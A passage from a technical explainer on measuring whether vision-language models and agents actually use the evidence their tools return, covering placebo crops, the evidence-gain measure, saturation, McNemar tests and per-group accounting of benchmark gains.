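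Writing the code may itself have contributed to those 3.8 points. Code for a chart question may list the values the model has read off the bars and set out the sum to be done, and this written reasoning remains in the record even if nobody runs the code. The tool-free prompt may also have disrupted the model, as it seems to have done on TreeBench.

The result-only scores are harder to interpret. On MathVerse, DeepEyesV2 scored 8.4 points lower with only the tool's result than with no tool, possibly because a number or an edited picture means little without the code that produced it. Deleting the call may therefore also make the evidence harder to use, so a low result-only score does not show that the call was influencing the answer by a shortcut.

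Thyme changed much less. On MathVerse it scored 47.3% with both the call and the result, 46.7% with the call only and 47.4% with the result only. Guo and colleagues conclude that the result preserves Thyme's behaviour better, because its right and wrong answers matched those of the full runs slightly more often with the result only. On the mathematics benchmarks, the match was 89.6% with the result only and 88.8% with the call only. However, Thyme called a tool in fewer than 1% of mathematics runs, so most of the mismatch must be ordinary variation between runs. The 0.8-point difference is therefore weak evidence about whether the call or the result matters more.

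Editing finished runs also brings back the leak described above. If a run has several calls, the model may have written the later ones after seeing real results, so those calls can carry information even when every result is empty. The format-only test may therefore understate how much the results contributed, though not in runs with a single call.

### A warning at the wrong moment

Evidence can also be a message about other evidence. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies such messages in agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of tool calls. The researchers' software checks each tool result for signs of corruption, such as a negative price, and attaches a warning to suspicious ones. In tasks where the researchers had deliberately corrupted a result, these warnings raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

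The obvious explanation is that the agent learns from the warning which result to distrust. To test this, Panthi and Abdelfattah compared a generic warning that a result "may be unreliable" with a placebo that differed only in timing. In the placebo condition, when the software detected a problem, it held the warning back and attached it to the next result that looked sound. Two models each attempted 57 tasks under every condition.

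The models completed 33 of 114 tasks with correctly timed warnings, 32 with misplaced warnings, and 26 with no warnings. The difference between correctly timed and misplaced warnings was 0.88 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14.

The interval still allows a modest benefit from good timing, so this result doesn't establish that timing is irrelevant. Panthi and Abdelfattah estimate that a study of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. The interval is narrower than that estimate would imply because the two conditions gave different outcomes on only 11 of the 114 tasks.

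The placebo also contained something useful, because every warning, wherever it was attached, listed other tools the agent could try. In a follow-up on the same tasks, the researchers attached a warning to every tool result, with or without this list. The models completed 43 of 114 tasks with the list, 30 without it and 29 with no warning at all. The list probably accounted for most of the improvement in both conditions of the earlier test too. When a placebo does as well as the real treatment, both may be ineffective or both may contain the same useful part. The researchers could tell which was true here only by testing the placebo's parts separately.

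### When the replacement never arrives

If a model doesn't call its tool, it never receives the placebo, so the comparison understates how strongly the model reacts to one. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) met this problem in a small pilot study, reported in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. They asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about medical scans and recorded their answers based on the image alone. They then offered the models an image-analysis tool that returned the opposite of the true finding, and asked again. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

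Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the wrong answer in three of the 15 cases it had answered correctly, an error rate of 20.0%. However, it had called the tool in only eight of the 15. In the other seven it never received the false finding, so its correct answers there don't show resistance to it. Among the eight cases in which it received the finding, the error rate was 37.5%.

Clinical trials have the same difficulty when patients don't take the drug they were assigned. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in their assigned group, whether or not they took the drug, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the plan. For Claude Sonnet 5, the intention-to-treat figure is 20.0%, the result when a faulty tool is available, and the per-protocol figure is 37.5%, the result when the model has read the false finding.

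The per-protocol figure also has a weakness, because the model chose which cases it includes. If Claude Sonnet 5 called the tool mainly when it was unsure, those eight answers may have been the easiest to overturn. The bias is smaller when an experimenter compares real crops with placebo crops, because a model decides whether to make its first call before receiving either. The experimenter can therefore restrict both conditions to questions on which the model made a call. For Thyme on V\*, that would leave roughly 19 of the 191 questions. The two questions it lost with random crops are 1 point of the whole benchmark but around 10 points of this subset, although two questions are too few to support a conclusion.

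*Reframe* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that Thyme can use a crop when it gets one. It supplied crops to several models on V\* instead of leaving each model to decide when and where to crop. Thyme scored 86.9% with crops of the correct region and 79.1% with random ones, a difference of 7.9 points before rounding, compared with 1.0 in the audit. The difference is larger here partly because the crops were better aimed and partly because Thyme received them at all. In ordinary use, Thyme's gain depends little on the crops, mostly because it so rarely requests one. A developer would fix that differently from the problem in a model like DeepEyes, which requests a crop every time but doesn't use it.

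In the medical pilot, Roy and colleagues also presented the same false finding as a sentence from a radiologist, placed directly in the conversation. Claude Opus 5 then abandoned 10 of 13 correct answers, compared with one of 13 when the finding came from the tool. The tool's finding did not always arrive, but counting only the cases in which it did left the model's error rate unchanged, so uneven delivery does not explain the gap. The sentence differed from the tool result in its format, its supposed source and how it reached the model, and Roy and colleagues do not claim to know which difference mattered. With only 20 scans, the exact rates are also very uncertain. To isolate the effect of content, an experimenter should send the placebo through the same channel and in the same format as the real evidence.

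### Choosing a placebo

The choice of placebo can change the result considerably. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, DeepEyesV2 scored 85.9% with correct crops, 78.5% with blank ones and 72.8% with random ones. The crop's content therefore adds 7.3 points when measured against blank crops and 13.1 against random ones. The model scored 83.8% with no tool, so both placebos lowered its accuracy. Running at least two kinds of placebo shows how far a conclusion depends on the choice, and reporting the number of tool calls under each shows whether the model began to retry after the swap.

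An experimenter can replace a crop with a region of the same size from elsewhere in the same picture, which preserves the look of a real crop. They should check that the new region leaves out the object in question and any other clue to the answer. Overlap with the original crop is most likely when crops are large. A blank image can't reveal any clues, but a model may treat it as a sign that the tool is broken. With either replacement, it helps to limit the model to one tool call or to force an answer at the end.

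**Extracted text** needs more care because the replacement text may make a claim about the image. *ToolGate* (2026) asked a model whether an object was visible in a photograph that definitely contained it, and added a line of text in place of an object detector's output. When the line reported that the detector had found the object, the model was almost certain that it was there. When the line reported that the detector had found no such object, the model's probability of saying "yes" fell to 0.142. An instruction to distrust tool output that contradicts the image raised it only to 0.461. A false report like this is misinformation, so using one as the replacement measures how easily a tool can mislead the model. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the extracted text with text from another region of the image or with an empty result. Text from another region is usually safer because an empty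 result can imply that there was nothing to read.

A video frame can be replaced with one from a different time or with an irrelevant one. A frame from a second earlier may show almost the same scene, so the time shift has to be long enough to exclude the relevant event. If the tool labels frames with their times, the replacement's label should show the requested time. Otherwise the model can detect the swap from the label alone.

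For **search results**, a reasonable placebo is a set of real pages retrieved for an unrelated question, with the same number of results, similar lengths and the same layout. The experimenter should check them for the correct answer and for plausible wrong answers, because a page that supports a wrong answer has the same fault as the false detector report. Pages on a completely different subject may lead an agent to search again if it can, as Mini-o3 did with its crops, so pages on a neighbouring topic that do not address the question are often better.

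## How much does each piece of evidence move the answer?

Replacing every crop in a run also changes what the model does next, so the drop in accuracy combines the value of the crops with the effect of a dozen failed searches. Wang and colleagues avoid this by replacing a single crop and checking the model's preferred answer before it can ask for another. They call this measure Visual Evidence Gain. *When Should a VLM Look?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a very similar measure to other vision-language models (VLMs), which read images as well as text.

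### Reading an answer in the middle of a run

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one, so we can read off an answer at any point. Wang and colleagues take everything in the run so far, append the marker that normally opens the model's final answer, and look at the probabilities of the next token. On a question with four options, that token should be A, B, C or D. They keep the probabilities of these four letters and rescale them to add up to 1.

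Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.44, B 0.20, C 0.12 and D 0.04. The remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are not options. Dividing by 0.80 turns the four figures into 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability gap *g* is the figure for the correct option minus the figure for its strongest rival:

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{strongest wrong option})$$

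Here the gap is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. It can range from −1, when the model assigns all the probability to one wrong option, to 1, when it assigns all of it to the right one.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes how first-token readings go wrong without an answer marker. For example, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" starts with the valid option letter A but means C. After an answer marker, an option letter naturally comes next.

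A forced reading can very accurately predict what the model would answer if it had to answer now. On forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a correlation of 0.982 between the probabilities from one forced reading and the answers the same model gave when forced to answer many times. This correlation does not show whether the model would have given the same answer if it had not been forced.

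### Three readings for each call

For each tool call, Wang and colleagues measure the gap before the call, after the call returns the real crop, and after the same call returns a placebo crop. They average the placebo measurement over three random crops. The run before the call and the text of the call are identical in the real and placebo branches.

The rise from the first reading to the second is the apparent gain. Part of it may come from making a call at all, and the placebo branch estimates that part. The evidence gain is what remains after subtracting it:

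$$\text{evidence gain} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{placebo}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{placebo}}$$

The reading before the call appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. To continue the example:

| Reading | Correct option | Strongest rival | Gap | Change from before the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | – |
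| After the real crop | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.80 | +0.50 |
| After the placebo crop | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.65 | +0.35 |

The apparent gain is 0.50, but 0.35 of it also occurs with an irrelevant crop, which leaves an evidence gain of 0.15. The correct option ranks first in all three readings, so comparing final answers would probably have shown no effect.

Wang and colleagues write that the shortcut from call to answer also cancels. The first reading cancels by arithmetic alone, but the shortcut cancels only if the call adds the same amount whichever crop follows. Peng and colleagues prove the result under that condition. The condition can't hold near the top of the scale: if writing the call already brings the gap to 0.95, even a perfect crop can add only 0.05. It also fails when the call and the crop help only in combination, and the evidence gain then includes their joint effect as if it came from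 the crop alone.

Some training methods for search agents use the apparent gain alone. *A²TGPO* (2026), for example, defines a turn's information gain as the change in the probability of the correct answer, with no placebo. In *CIGPO* (2026), gains of this kind added up to an average of 4.06 per run when the final answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong. The paper warns that the difference may arise because the questions answered correctly were easier. Without a placebo, it is unclear how much of either figure came from what the model read.

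### Four calls from one model

Peng and colleagues show four calls by an early version of their own model. They report the probability of the correct option instead of the gap, but you can otherwise read the results the same way.

| What happened | Before | Real crop | Placebo crops | Apparent gain | Evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crop showed which side of a dog a shopping cart was on | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 | +0.56 | +0.48 |
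| Any crop made the model surer | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.95 | +0.23 | −0.07 |
| The model already knew the colour of a shovel | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| The crop left out the man the question asked about | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.78 | −0.39 |

The first call shows how tool use should work. In the second, random patches did slightly better than the real crop, so a measure without a placebo would have wrongly credited the crop with 0.23.

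In the last call, the question was about a man in green shorts, but the crop showed a boat without him, and the model relied on the crop and abandoned a correct answer. Evidence gain measures movement towards the correct answer, so a negative value can come from heavy use of bad evidence, and an average near zero can come from large movements in opposite directions.

### What single crops did on V\*

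Wang and colleagues took these readings for three of their six models. The table gives averages over all calls on V\*.

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent gain | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Gain with a placebo crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Evidence gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with an evidence gain within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with an evidence gain beyond 0.1 in either direction | 13% | 34% | 29% |
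| Evidence gain in runs that ended right | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.28 |
| Evidence gain in runs that ended wrong | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.20 |

DeepEyes has by far the largest apparent gain, but 87% of it also appears with an irrelevant crop. This fits the earlier result that random crops leave its accuracy unchanged. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an irrelevant crop has no effect on average, so nearly all of the apparent gain comes from what the crops show.

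DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have nearly the same average, 0.053 and 0.063, but behave quite differently. Four in five DeepEyes crops have almost no effect, and a few have a large one. Most Mini-o3 crops do have an effect, but some move the model towards the correct option and others away from it. The spread is therefore a better first check than the mean of whether a model uses its evidence. Wang and colleagues call DeepEyes "structurally inactive", which is fair for most of its calls but a little too strong for the 13% that moved the gap by more than 0.1.

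In runs that ended wrong, Qwen3-VL-8B's real crops moved it further from the correct option than random crops did. Some of this difference is expected, because a run is more likely to end wrong if its crops move the model away from the correct option. The difference still shows that these measured shifts are related to the model's final answers.

For Mini-o3, the evidence gain falls with each further call:

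| Position of the call | Mini-o3: calls | Mini-o3: evidence gain | Mini-o3: calls below −0.05 | Qwen3-VL-8B: calls | Qwen3-VL-8B: evidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 171 | 0.104 | 11.1% | 181 | 0.196 |
| Second | 100 | 0.070 | 16.0% | 53 | 0.273 |
| Third | 42 | 0.032 | 19.0% | 13 | 0.271 |
| Fourth or later | 126 | 0.011 | 20.6% | 17 | 0.033 |

Only 42 Mini-o3 runs reached a third call, so the 126 later calls come from at most 42 of the 191 questions, presumably the hard ones. Later and earlier calls therefore differ in their questions as well as their positions, and the decline doesn't show how stopping after two or three crops would have changed the same runs. Qwen3-VL-8B's crops stayed as useful through the third call. The drop in its last row is based on 17 calls, too few to tell whether it is real.

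### Saturation

A crop can also have no effect because the model already has the answer. Wang and colleagues count a call as saturated if the gap before it is above 0.95. By this definition, 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls are saturated, compared with 37% of DeepEyes's and 21% of Mini-o3's.

Qwen3-VL-8B's average evidence gain is 0.198 overall, but it is about zero on saturated calls and 0.55 on the rest. Its crops help a great deal when it can't yet answer the question, but it makes most of them when it already can.

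DeepEyes usually gained almost nothing from the crop, even in unsaturated calls, where there was room for it to help. Of these calls, 73.5% had an evidence gain within 0.01 of zero, compared with 10.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsaturated first calls and 16.7% of Mini-o3's. A developer could make Qwen3-VL-8B more efficient by training it to call less often, but DeepEyes would first need training to use the crops it receives.

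Wang and colleagues describe the contribution of a saturated call as mechanically bounded near zero. That is true of the apparent gain, since the gap can't rise above 1. The evidence gain isn't bounded near zero, because the placebo can make a confident model less confident. The shovel question in the table of four calls is close to this case. The real crop added nothing to an answer the model already had, but the evidence gain was still 0.21.

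### Calls after the answer has settled

Saturation before the first call means that the model had no need to start. A model can also start for good reason and then fail to stop. To measure this, Wang and colleagues define a post-saturation over-extension rate:

$$\Pr\left(g_{k-1} > 0.95 \mid k \ge 2,\; g_0 \le 0.95\right)$$

Here *k* is the position of the call, $g_{k-1}$ is the gap just before it, and $g_0$ is the gap before the first call. The rate is the share of second and later calls that came after the gap had passed 0.95, counting only runs that were not saturated at the start. If a run starts at 0.40, reaches 0.97 after one crop and then has two more calls, both of those calls count as over-extension. A run that starts at 0.98 adds to the saturation rate but is excluded from this one.

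On V\*, all of Qwen3-VL-8B's over-extended calls came second or third in the run, while Mini-o3's occurred about evenly at every position. DeepEyes never called its tool again after the first turn, so it has no rate.

Although the word "over-extension" suggests a mistake, it can be identified only in hindsight, because the gap depends on the correct answer, which the model doesn't have. A model that is just as sure of a wrong option has a gap near −1, and another look may be its only chance to recover. A rule that told models to stop once they were confident would end runs of both kinds, whether the model was right or wrong. Peng and colleagues, whose scoring penalises looks that merely confirm an answer, similarly acknowledge that they did not test whether such looks make a model more robust on unfamiliar images. The saturation and over-extension figures also sort whole runs into groups,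 which helps in finding where an accuracy gain is concentrated.

### Questions without answer options

Many questions have no list of options, so there is no strongest rival to subtract. For these, Wang and colleagues measure how probable the model finds the correct answer, word piece by word piece. If the answer consists of *L* tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the reading is

$$g_{\text{open}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid \text{run so far},\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

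For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, this gives (−0.69 − 0.22) / 2 = −0.46. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Dividing by *L* keeps long answers comparable with short ones, since each token adds a negative term to the sum. The evidence gain is again the reading after the real crop minus the reading after the placebo.

On VisualProbe, the median evidence gain in correct runs was +0.001 nats per token for DeepEyes, +0.012 for Mini-o3 and +0.017 for Qwen3-VL-8B. In wrong runs, the medians were −0.033, −0.165 and −0.416. In Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong runs, the typical real crop thus made each token of the correct answer about a third less probable than a random crop did. The models rank in the same order as on V\*, but the values vary widely, and the middle half of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong runs spans 4.3 nats.

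Mini-o3's accuracy gain on VisualProbe was the largest in the audit, which seems hard to reconcile with a median of 0.012. Most likely, a minority of calls are very helpful but have little effect on the median, and these may be the calls that correct wrong answers.

The cutoffs of 0.95 for saturation and 0.01 for a negligible effect have no meaning on the log-probability scale. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 nats, but the model would still almost certainly write something else. An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 may decide the answer, even though it adds only 0.6 nats. The correct answer's log-probability alone also doesn't show whether that answer is the most likely one, because it doesn't include the probabilities of competing answers.

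Peng and colleagues show how much the scales differ. To estimate how often a crop with no evidence would pass as useful by chance, they substituted a random crop for the real one and compared it with the average of the other random crops. The substitute passed if its reading exceeded that average by more than the cutoff and the call's apparent gain also exceeded the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05, about 2.4% of these comparisons passed on V\*, compared with 16.6% on free-form questions. They had to raise the free-form cutoff to 0.44 nats per token to bring the rate down to 3%.

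### Noise, repeats and a second benchmark

The same exercise casts doubt on the cutoff of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues use on multiple-choice questions. The cutoff is a fifth of the value that Peng and colleagues needed, even though the gap between the correct option and its strongest rival varies more than the probability of the correct option alone. Any probability that moves from the rival to the correct option changes the gap by twice that amount. Some calls may therefore fall outside Wang and colleagues' near-zero band only because of the random choice of crops. This doesn't undermine DeepEyes's 81%, because noise would push calls out of the band and make the figure too low.

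Averaging over many calls removes most of this noise. Over four random seeds, the mean evidence gain on V\* was 0.063 for Mini-o3 (standard deviation 0.004) and 0.194 for Qwen3-VL-8B (standard deviation 0.018). In every repeat, both models' average gain was positive in correct runs and negative in wrong runs. The repeats capture random variation in the models' wording and in the choice of placebo crops, but they all use the same 191 questions, so they can't show how much the averages would change with other questions.

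HR-Bench-4K gives some idea of that.

| | V\*: evidence gain | HR-Bench-4K: evidence gain | V\*: near zero | HR-Bench-4K: near zero | V\*: saturated | HR-Bench-4K: saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.053 | −0.011 | 81% | 86.9% | 37% | 34.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 29% | 25.4% | 21% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.198 | 0.036 | 56% | 64.6% | 64% | 58.3% |

Each model has similar shares of near-zero and saturated calls on both benchmarks, but the size of the evidence gains differs. Qwen3-VL-8B's average evidence gain is less than a fifth of what it was on V\*. If its saturated calls contribute about nothing, as Wang and colleagues report, the unsaturated ones must average roughly 0.09, compared with 0.55 on V\*. Its accuracy gain fell much less, from 6.9 points to 5.0. So the average evidence gain is a poor guide to how many extra questions a tool will help solve.

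Peng and colleagues' results provide a further check, using a different prompt for the forced answer and a stricter rule: a visual call is spurious unless the real crop beats both the random crops and an immediate answer by more than 0.05. On V\*, 87.4% of DeepEyes's calls were spurious, the highest rate among the seven released models they tested, compared with 40.7% of Mini-o3's. They scored each model's calls using that model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model would look worse than it is. When they scored all the calls with one common model instead, only two adjacent models in the ranking swapped places.

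The choice of placebo matters more than these figures suggest. When Peng and colleagues replaced the random crops with a plain grey patch on calls by their early model, 90% of the calls kept the same label, used or not used. But only 15.1% of calls counted as used with random crops, so labelling every call unused would have matched 84.9% of the labels. Their percentages imply that only about 62% of the calls that counted as used with random crops still did with a grey patch. The number of random crops made less difference. With one instead of three, 94.7% of all calls kept the same label.

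### An unnatural place to read an answer

Measuring a model's answer just before a tool call forces it to answer when it was about to look closer. The forced answer may not reflect which answer, if any, the model favored at that point.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, studied such forced answers in two models that solve mathematics problems by writing long chains of reasoning. They stopped each run at many points and asked for the answer with two differently worded prompts. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% of the time in the final third. They also read 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. In 56.7% of these, the model had not yet settled on any answer, and another 18.7% were artefacts of the output format.

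These runs are far longer than a typical run on V\*, where the model also has only a few options to choose from, so the rates will not carry over. The problem probably occurs there too, and it affects the apparent gain most. DeepEyes gains nothing from its tool on V\*. If an irrelevant crop moved the model 0.359 closer to the correct answer in ordinary use, the tool should raise its score. More likely, the reading before the call is too low. DeepEyes has learned to answer after a crop comes back, and any crop, even an irrelevant one, returns it to a familiar situation. Some of the apparent shortcut effect would then come from where the experimenter chose to interrupt the run.

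The evidence gain escapes this particular problem because the reading before the call cancels. Saturation and over-extension do not, since both depend on it.

The two remaining readings are also somewhat unnatural. A model usually writes a few sentences about a crop before it answers, and the forced reading prevents that. If the question is how many bottles on a shelf are green, the crop may help only after the model has counted them.

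There is good reason to think that the evidence gain identifies crops that affect the model's answer. Peng and colleagues took 1,835 calls by the seven released models, replaced the real crop with each of three random ones and obtained the answer again. When both the apparent gain and the evidence gain were positive, the answer changed in 33.3% of cases. When only the apparent gain was positive, it changed in 2.2%, about as rarely as when neither was (2.0%). Even in the first group, two thirds of the replacements left the answer unchanged, as one would expect because the evidence gain also registers changes in confidence.

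### Effects that come later

A crop can be essential without moving the answer when the model receives it. Suppose a model has to read a small sign in a street scene. Its first crop shows where the sign is, and its second makes the lettering legible. The first crop may have an evidence gain of zero, even though the model needed it to place the second. If two crops show the same sign equally well, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none. For such reasons, the gains of single calls do not add up to the value of the whole run, as Peng and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues likewise present their gain as a local estimate of the model's immediate preference.

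The effect of continuing past the first crop on accuracy varies between models. Peng and colleagues had three versions of their model answer on V\* as soon as the first crop arrived, then compared the results with complete runs. With the complete run, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 89.5% for the version trained with their own method, and from 76.4% to 80.1% for one trained only on whether its answers were correct. It fell from 75.4% to 71.7% for the early version. Written reasoning steps are hard to score for the same reason, since one step often matters only through those that follow.

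### When the placebo misleads

The formula subtracts the placebo reading, so anything that lowers this reading raises the evidence gain. If the placebo in the worked example had reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.10, the evidence gain would have been 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is more than the apparent gain of 0.50. An evidence gain larger than the apparent gain is a sign that the placebo itself reduced the gap.

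For the three models on V\*, the average placebo crop did not lower the gap, so harmful placebos can't explain their averages as a whole. Random crops did lower accuracy for the models that Peng and colleagues stopped at the first call. Their best version got 78.5% right when it answered at once, 74.3% after a random crop and 85.3% after the real one. The real crop therefore raised accuracy by 11.0 points compared with a random crop and 6.8 compared with no crop. To account for this difference, Peng and colleagues take the smaller of the apparent gain and the evidence gain, a cautious rule they designed for use as a training reward.

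### Doing without probabilities

All of these readings require knowing the correct answer, so they work on benchmarks but not on users' questions. They also require the model's token probabilities and the ability to restart a run with a different crop, which Wang and colleagues could not get for commercial models such as OpenAI's o3.

There are partial substitutes. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores a crop by asking the model a yes-or-no question. Crops that contained the relevant region scored much higher than random crops or plausible distractors, though the paper stresses that the score is not an exact estimate of information gain. The score also reflects whether a crop would be useful, not whether the model went on to use it. Peng and colleagues had a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the runs of other models and report its own probabilities.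 This tests whether the crop would help an outside reader, but doesn't establish whether the model that produced the run used it.

Yuan and colleagues need only final answers. From a model's accuracies with correct, random and blank crops, they compute a dependence score:

$$\text{dependence} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{placebo}}}{100 - A_{\text{placebo}}}$$

$A_{\text{correct}}$ is the percentage accuracy with correct crops, and $A_{\text{placebo}}$ is the average of the accuracies with random and blank crops. The score is the net share of placebo errors that the correct crop fixes. Dividing by the errors, like setting aside saturated calls, adjusts for models that have few errors to fix. On V\*, DeepEyes scored 19.5, Pixel Reasoner 23.3, Thyme 34.2 and DeepEyesV2 41.9.

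For DeepEyes, this amounts to seven questions out of 36, so small differences between models mean little. Harmful placebos can also distort this score in the same way. DeepEyesV2 has the highest score of the four, but much of it reflects harm from bad crops rather than benefit from good ones, because both placebos lowered its accuracy. If we replace $A_{\text{placebo}}$ with the no-tool accuracy, DeepEyes stays at 19.5 and DeepEyesV2 drops to 12.9, the lowest of the four.

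## What does it show that a gain comes from few questions?

Wang and colleagues also conclude that most of each model's accuracy gain comes from a minority of runs in which the model used its crops well. This is partly arithmetic, because a modest gain can always come from a few questions.

If *R* is the number of questions the tool repairs (wrong without it, right with it), *B* is the number it breaks (right without it, wrong with it) and *N* is the number of questions, then

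$$\text{accuracy gain} = \frac{R - B}{N}$$

In the example with 200 questions, the model got 150 right without the tool and 162 with it. Suppose the tool changed 20 answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. The other 172 questions had the same result both times, 142 right and 30 wrong. The gain of 6 points is then a net change of 12 questions.

The tool could have repaired at most 50 questions, because the model got only 50 wrong without it. On V\*, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% without its tool, so at most about 30 of the 191 questions could have contributed to its gain. Whenever a model scores above 50% without a tool, the tool can repair only a minority of the questions, whether or not the model uses the evidence.

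### Testing the flips

A small net change could also be chance. The usual check is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the questions with the same result in both conditions. If the tool made no difference on average, each flip would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The test gives the probability that *R* + *B* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed flips:

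$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(R,B)} \binom{R+B}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{R+B}$$

With 20 repairs and 8 breaks, *p* is 0.036. If repairs and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one experiment in 28. The same net gain of 12 questions can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on the total number of repairs and breaks.

| Repaired | Broken | Gain (points) | *p* |
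|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 28 | 6 | 0.18 |

The most convincing gain in the table comes from the fewest changed questions, so a small number of changed questions doesn't by itself make a gain weak.

*p* also doesn't measure the size of a gain. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method repairs eight of 20 tasks and breaks one. The gain is 35 points, but *p* is 0.039, almost the same as for the 6-point gain on 200 questions.

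This version of the test also tends to raise fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, and its false alarm rate averaged only 2.0%. They recommend a "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it lowers the 0.036 in the example to 0.024. The choice of version can change whether a result passes the 5% threshold. In one of their medical examples, 16 of 161 cancer patients gained a complete response after further treatment and six lost theirs, which gives 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-*p*.

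On V\*, Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of 6.9 points is about 13 questions. The audit reports the net gain but not how many answers the tool fixed (*R*) or broke (*B*). The model got 17 questions wrong with its tool, so *B* is between 0 and 17. If the scores came from a single pair of runs, *p* could be from 0.0002 to about 0.08. Anyone reporting a tool's gain can remove this uncertainty by publishing *R* and *B*.

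Answers flip between right and wrong even across two runs of the same system. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, about 25 answers will change from wrong to right on a second run, and about 25 from right to wrong. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this variation between runs is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated runs reduces the smallest difference that a paired comparison can reliably detect from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

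Sida Wang also warns that a few questions cannot give a reliable signal when the variation between runs is high. One run with the tool and one without may be enough to show that a gain exists, but not which questions produced it. Identifying those questions requires running each one several times in both conditions and comparing success rates. A question that the model solves in 40% of runs without the tool and 90% with it adds an average of half a correct answer to the gain.

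### Sorting runs into four groups

Wang and colleagues look for the source of the gain by sorting runs according to how the model used its tool. Their rule relies on two of the readings described earlier: the gap, which is the correct option's lead over its strongest rival, and the evidence gain of each crop. It applies these steps in order:

1. A run without a tool call goes into the **no-call** group.
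2. A run is **calling without looking** if the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop in the run had an evidence gain of at least 0.01.
3. A run is **looking without planning** if it reached the limit of twelve calls, or if the model made another call after an earlier crop had brought the gap above 0.95.
4. Every other run is **calibrated**.

Suppose a run starts with a gap of 0.40, and one crop with an evidence gain of 0.30 raises the gap to 0.97. The run counts as calibrated if the model then answers, and as looking without planning if the model requests another crop first.

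The labels correspond to a difference in what the models write. For DeepEyes, Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3, Wang and colleagues checked whether the text before a call already stated the model's eventual answer. It did in about 58% of the runs labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

To divide the gain among the groups, they multiply each group's share of the runs, $s_j$, by the average difference in accuracy with and without the tool on that group's questions, $d_j$:

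$$\text{accuracy gain} = \sum_j s_j\, d_j$$

Calibrated runs make up 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's total, and accuracy on their questions was 36.2 points higher with the tool, so this group contributes 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The table gives each group's contribution on V\* in points, with its share of the runs in brackets.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Whole gain |
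|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 (19.4%) | −0.5 (72.8%) | 0.0 (0.0%) | +0.5 (7.9%) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.2 (13.1%) | +2.0 (58.6%) | −0.9 (4.2%) | +3.5 (24.1%) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.5 (5.2%) | −0.2 (70.7%) | −0.1 (3.1%) | +7.6 (20.9%) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | −0.3 (10.5%) | +1.9 (34.6%) | +0.6 (9.9%) | +3.3 (45.0%) | +5.5 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the 40 calibrated runs contribute slightly more than the whole gain, and the other 151 reduce it slightly. For Mini-o3, the calibrated runs contribute 3.3 of the 5.5 points gained. Wang and colleagues point out that only the calibrated group contributes positively for all four models, although DeepEyes's 0.5 points come from a single question.

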